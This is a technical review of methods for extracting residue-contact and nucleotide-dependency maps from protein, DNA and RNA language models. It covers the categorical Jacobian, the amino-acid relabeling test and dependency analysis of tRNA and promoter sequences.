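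Suppose a protein has a positively charged lysine (K) at position 10 that touches a negatively charged glutamate (E) at position 60. Their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation turns the K into an E, the two negative charges repel each other and the fold may weaken. A second mutation, from E to K at position 60, would restore the attraction. Related species are therefore more likely to have K and E, or E and K, at these positions than two of the same letter.

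Biologists look for such patterns by lining up related proteins from many species in a table called an alignment, with one row per protein and one column per position. If the letters in two columns vary together, the positions may be in contact. But if position 10 touches 60 and 60 touches 95, 10 and 95 may vary together without touching. Two classical methods, inverse covariance and the Potts model, separate direct links from indirect ones. Both produce a table of couplings for each pair of positions, with one number for each combination of letters.

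### The categorical Jacobian

Protein language models don't need an alignment. ESM-2, the most studied of them, learned from millions of separate sequences by predicting hidden amino acids. For a given protein, it returns twenty logits at every position, one per amino acid.

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, introduced a swap test for such models, called the categorical Jacobian. The experimenter replaces the letter at position $i$ with each of the 19 other amino acids in turn and records how every logit at every other position changes:

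$$J_{i,a,j,b} = z_{j,b}\left(x^{(i \to a)}\right) - z_{j,b}(x)$$

Here $z_{j,b}$ is the logit for amino acid $b$ at position $j$, and $x^{(i \to a)}$ is the protein $x$ with amino acid $a$ at position $i$. A protein of length $L$ needs $19L$ runs plus one on the original, or 1,445 for ubiquitin.

The next step is to centre the table by subtracting its averages over $a$ and over $b$. The average over $b$ removes any constant added to all twenty logits at a position. The experimenter then reduces the numbers for each pair of positions to one, by squaring them, adding them up and taking the root:

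$$m_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} \tilde{J}_{i,a,j,b}^{\,2}}$$

where $\tilde{J}$ is the centred table.

Some positions affect nearly everything, and would seem to be in contact with the whole protein. A last correction subtracts the score one would expect from each position's general level:

$$c_{ij} = m_{ij} - \frac{\bar{m}_{i\cdot}\,\bar{m}_{\cdot j}}{\bar{m}}$$

The three averages are over row $i$, column $j$ and the whole table. Averaging the scores for $i$ to $j$ and $j$ to $i$ gives one score per pair, and the pairs with the highest scores are the predicted contacts.

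The method gives the right result on a model whose couplings are known. In a Potts model, the logit for $b$ at position $j$ is a constant plus one coupling for each of the other positions. Swapping the letter at $i$ changes only the coupling between $i$ and $j$, whatever the rest of the protein contains, so the categorical Jacobian returns the model's couplings. ESM-2 isn't additive in this way, and Zhang and colleagues learned little from very small changes to its input. On 383 proteins, replacing the whole letter predicted contacts better than using gradients did.

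### How many of the predicted contacts are real?

Zhang and colleagues tested the maps on 1,431 proteins with known structures, each 200 to 600 amino acids long. They took the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs among positions more than 24 apart and calculated the percentage that were real contacts (within 10 Å, a looser standard than usual). Maps from the three-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 averaged 80%. Inverse covariance, applied to alignments of the same proteins, reached 67%. A predictor trained on known structures, with ESM-2's internal states as input, reached 87%.

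For a protein of 300 amino acids, 80% means that about 120 of the 150 top-ranked pairs are real, out of nearly 38,000 candidates. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) report replicating the result on 1,412 of the proteins. The three-billion-parameter model was more accurate than one with eight million parameters on nearly all of them.

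These proteins suit the method, though, because Zhang and colleagues chose ones with more than 1,000 known relatives, many of which ESM-2 had probably trained on. In *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Thorstenson (2026) looked for proteins that a mid-sized ESM-2, with 650 million parameters, was unlikely to have been trained on. He started with 553 whose structures became public after the model's training data was collected, and removed any with a close match in a current sequence database. That left 56, of which 29 were long enough and not needed for another step. Of the categorical Jacobian's top pairs, 73% were correct on 200 of Zhang and colleagues' proteins, compared with 37% on the 29 new ones.

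Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on how much familiarity with the proteins raised the earlier scores, because the new proteins may also be harder. But 37% is still far better than chance, so the maps contain information about proteins the model hasn't memorised.

The same information was available without any swaps. Thorstenson used ten proteins with known structures to find the ten attention heads whose weights best matched the contacts, then averaged those heads' weights on the 29 test proteins. This took one run per protein and was right 46% of the time. The best single head was right 40% of the time, which isn't significantly different from the categorical Jacobian's 37%. On two models that predict each amino acid only from the ones before it, neither method found many contacts, and a version of the Jacobian based on internal states was right at most about 6% of the time.

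### Several ways to make the same map

A map that finds most of a protein's contacts carries information about the protein's structure, but it doesn't establish how the model gets that information. ESM-2 could produce such a map by learning the physics of folding, by storing couplings for each family of proteins, or by recognising common fragments and remembering which ones tend to touch.

Zhang and colleagues use 18 shortened proteins, which cells make by leaving out part of a gene's message, to argue that ESM-2 has not learned the physics of folding. The missing part usually supports the rest of the fold, so without it the chain would probably not fold in the same way. ESMFold, which builds structures from ESM-2's internal states, still predicted the original fold with a piece cut out, leaving water-repelling patches exposed. AlphaFold2, which uses alignments, did the same. These predictions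 are probably wrong, but nobody has measured the real structures of the shortened proteins to confirm it.

To distinguish the other two explanations, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein except two touching fragments of 11 amino acids, then revealed more of it. The model recovered half of these contacts once it had about 16 neighbouring amino acids on each side. Revealing neighbours worked about three times as well as revealing the same number of amino acids at random. In a protein called SusD, the model missed one contact with 13 neighbours on each side and fully recovered it with 14. The model therefore seems more likely to be recognising a pair of fragments than identifying the whole protein, although Zhang and colleagues don't rule out that it can identify the protein's family from a long enough fragment.

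They also found that ESM-2's couplings resemble those from inverse covariance, and that the resemblance grows with model size before levelling off. Many researchers take this, along with the accurate contacts, as a sign that protein models have learned the same evolutionary statistics that the classical methods calculate.

### Renaming the amino acids

Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, challenge that reading with a test that doesn't depend on accuracy. They rename the twenty amino acids with a one-to-one code and apply it to every sequence. Suppose that half the proteins in an alignment have K at position 10 and E at position 60, and the other half have E and K. If K becomes G and E becomes W, half now have G and W and the other half W and G. The two columns are linked exactly as strongly as before. (The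 earlier relabelled multiplier had its answers renamed, whereas here it's the inputs that change.)

A method that uses only such statistics must therefore predict the same contacts. For inverse covariance the proof takes one line. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the alignment and $\lambda$ a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Renaming only reorders the rows and columns of $C$, which turns it into $Q^\top C Q$ for some reordering matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$. Then

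$$\left(Q^\top C Q + \lambda I\right)^{-1} = Q^\top \left(C + \lambda I\right)^{-1} Q$$

The couplings for each pair of positions are the same numbers in a different order, and the root of the sum of their squares doesn't depend on the order. Batra and Keluskar prove a similar result for Potts models. Both proofs require treating all amino acids alike. When Batra and Keluskar let $\lambda$ vary by up to 50% between amino acids, some scores moved by 12% of their range.

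They then gave renamed sequences to three kinds of protein model and measured the overlap, the share of a model's original top contacts that it still predicts after the renaming. Some codes were random, and others swapped letters only within groups of chemically similar amino acids, such as K and R, which are both positively charged. Five amino acids have no such partner, so the second kind of code changed at most 15 letters.

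| Method | Proteins or families | 6 letters renamed at random | All 20 renamed at random | 15 renamed within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | 9 | 0.354 | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 4 | 0.471 | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY | 3 | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Inverse covariance | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For ESM-2, an overlap of 0.015 is about what chance would give. Model size made no difference under random codes, where the smallest ESM-2 had an overlap of 0.042 and the largest 0.035. On ubiquitin, the share of ESM-2's top pairs that were real contacts fell from 74% to 5%, while the share for inverse covariance stayed at 32%. The contact predictor trained on known structures failed in the same way, so the categorical Jacobian did not cause the failure.

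The number of changed letters doesn't explain the collapse. In cytochrome c, a code that swapped amino acids only within the chemical groups changed 76 of the 104 positions, and ESM-2 kept 35 to 37 of its 52 top contacts. When Batra and Keluskar put random amino acids at the same 76 positions, ESM-2 kept one or none. They conclude that the models rely on particular amino acids ("alphabet anchoring"), and that accurate contacts don't prove that a model computes them from evolutionary statistics.

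### A wrong computation or an unfamiliar input?

A renamed protein is unlike anything in the training data, and unnatural inputs can disrupt a model's predictions whatever method it uses. Batra and Keluskar tried to separate the two explanations by measuring how improbable each renamed sequence was according to ESM-2. More improbable sequences tended to lose more contacts (the correlation was −0.70). But under random codes, improbability stopped rising after six letters while the overlap kept falling, from 0.354 to 0.015. Under codes within groups, improbability kept rising while the overlap stayed above 0.65.

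The second finding is more persuasive because it shows that a sequence can be very improbable and still keep most of its map. The first could be a floor effect, if renaming six letters already makes a protein about as improbable as it can get while leaving a few recognisable fragments. Replacing letters with chemically similar ones doesn't always preserve the map. When the code did this on protein G, the overlap was only 0.07.

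ESM-2 poses a more basic difficulty because its input is a single sequence. Any evolutionary statistics it uses must be stored in its weights, in terms of the usual amino-acid letters. Suppose it held a perfect Potts model for every protein family and used the letters of the input to choose the right one. Its predictions would depend entirely on evolutionary statistics, but the model would still fail the test because a renamed protein would match no family. The classical methods avoid this problem because they calculate new couplings from the renamed alignment. The equivalent for ESM-2 would be to rename the letters in its vocabulary as well, and it would then return exactly the original map.

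MSA Transformer is a fairer comparison because it takes a whole alignment as input, and the renamed alignment still contains everything that inverse covariance needs. Even so, the model's overlap fell to 0.147. This is the study's best evidence that a model doesn't calculate contacts from the alignment's statistics alone, though it comes from only four families. The model may still calculate something like a covariance, but with weights that work only for the letters it trained on.

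A correct model can fail the test. If 2 and 7 exchange names, 12 × 34 = 408 becomes 17 × 34 = 408, and a model that multiplies correctly will answer 578. It fails because the values of the digits matter. The chemistry of amino acids also matters. A chain with its charged and water-repelling parts exchanged would probably not fold like the original, so a model that had learned the physics of folding should change its prediction. The test therefore rules out one specific claim, that the model treats amino acids as interchangeable symbols and uses only how they vary together. It can't show which of the remaining explanations is right.

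### Dependency maps for DNA and RNA

DNA has only four letters, A, C, G and T, called nucleotides. Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, replace each one with the three others and record how the model's probabilities change elsewhere. They measure the change in odds, $p/(1-p)$, and keep only the largest:

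$$e_{ij} = \max_{a,b}\left|\log_2 \frac{\text{odds}(n_j = b \mid n_i = a)}{\text{odds}(n_j = b \mid n_i = \text{original})}\right|$$

Here $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the nucleotides at the two positions. If a swap raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the odds go from 1 to 4 and the score is 2.

The clearest check uses RNA, the working copy of DNA. An RNA strand can fold back on itself so that A pairs with U (written T in the DNA sequence) and G pairs with C. Cells use small folded RNAs called tRNAs to build proteins. Across 172 yeast tRNAs, the dependency maps identified the paired positions almost perfectly. Gradients did worse, as did masking a nucleotide instead of replacing it.

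The changes also went in the right direction. In one yeast tRNA, the T at position 1 pairs with the A at position 72. When the researchers changed position 1 to an A, the odds of a T at position 72 changed the most, and T is the nucleotide that pairs with A. This expected-change test is better evidence that the model has learned the pairing rule than a strong cell in the map would be.

Other measurements supported the maps. In one experiment, biologists made 8,635 changes to nine human promoters (stretches of DNA that help switch genes on) and measured the effect on gene activity. A nucleotide's average influence on the model's predictions at other positions matched these effects better than its conservation across species did, and about as well as Borzoi, a model trained on measurements of gene activity. In a database of disease-linked variants, however, average influence did no better than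 conservation. The maps also showed where 68 yeast proteins bind to DNA about as accurately as search patterns derived from binding experiments. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* reports similar dependencies at binding sites and splice sites in a newer model.

The strongest confirmation came from folded RNA structures that nobody had described. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues searched the dependency maps of the bacterium *E. coli* for signs of such structures. They also treated living cells with a chemical that marks A and C nucleotides when they aren't paired. The marks and the variation among related sequences both supported four new structures. These four successes don't show how often such predictions are right, but memorised descriptions can't explain them, because none existed.

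Some strong cells had nothing to do with biology. One family of models processes DNA in blocks of six nucleotides, which produced 6 × 6 squares along the diagonal of its maps. Repeated sequences also produced lines of strong cells, because a model can predict one copy from the other. An inverted repeat gives the same kind of line as a folded RNA, so the line alone doesn't show which of the two the model has detected. Models trained on many species learned about the structure of human tRNAs, even some trained without human DNA, while models trained only on the human genome learned almost nothing about it.

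Teng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found the categorical Jacobian too noisy on RNA models and attributed the noise to RNA's four-letter alphabet (*Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL*). They measure changes in the model's internal states instead of its logits. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues got good results on RNA with different models and a different score, so the alphabet can't be the whole explanation.

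Teng and colleagues also describe how RhoFold+, a program that predicts RNA structures with the help of a language model, accurately predicted the shape of TAR, a short piece of HIV's RNA. The language model's map showed no couplings for TAR, and the only related sequences RhoFold+ found were fragments of TAR itself. However, measured structures of TAR are common in public databases. For another RNA, with no published structure and no known relatives, RhoFold+ predicted a straight strand with no base pairs, although experiments indicate that it folds. Teng and colleagues conclude that the program had memorised TAR. They chose the two RNAs to show this contrast, and don't claim that such programs always work this way.
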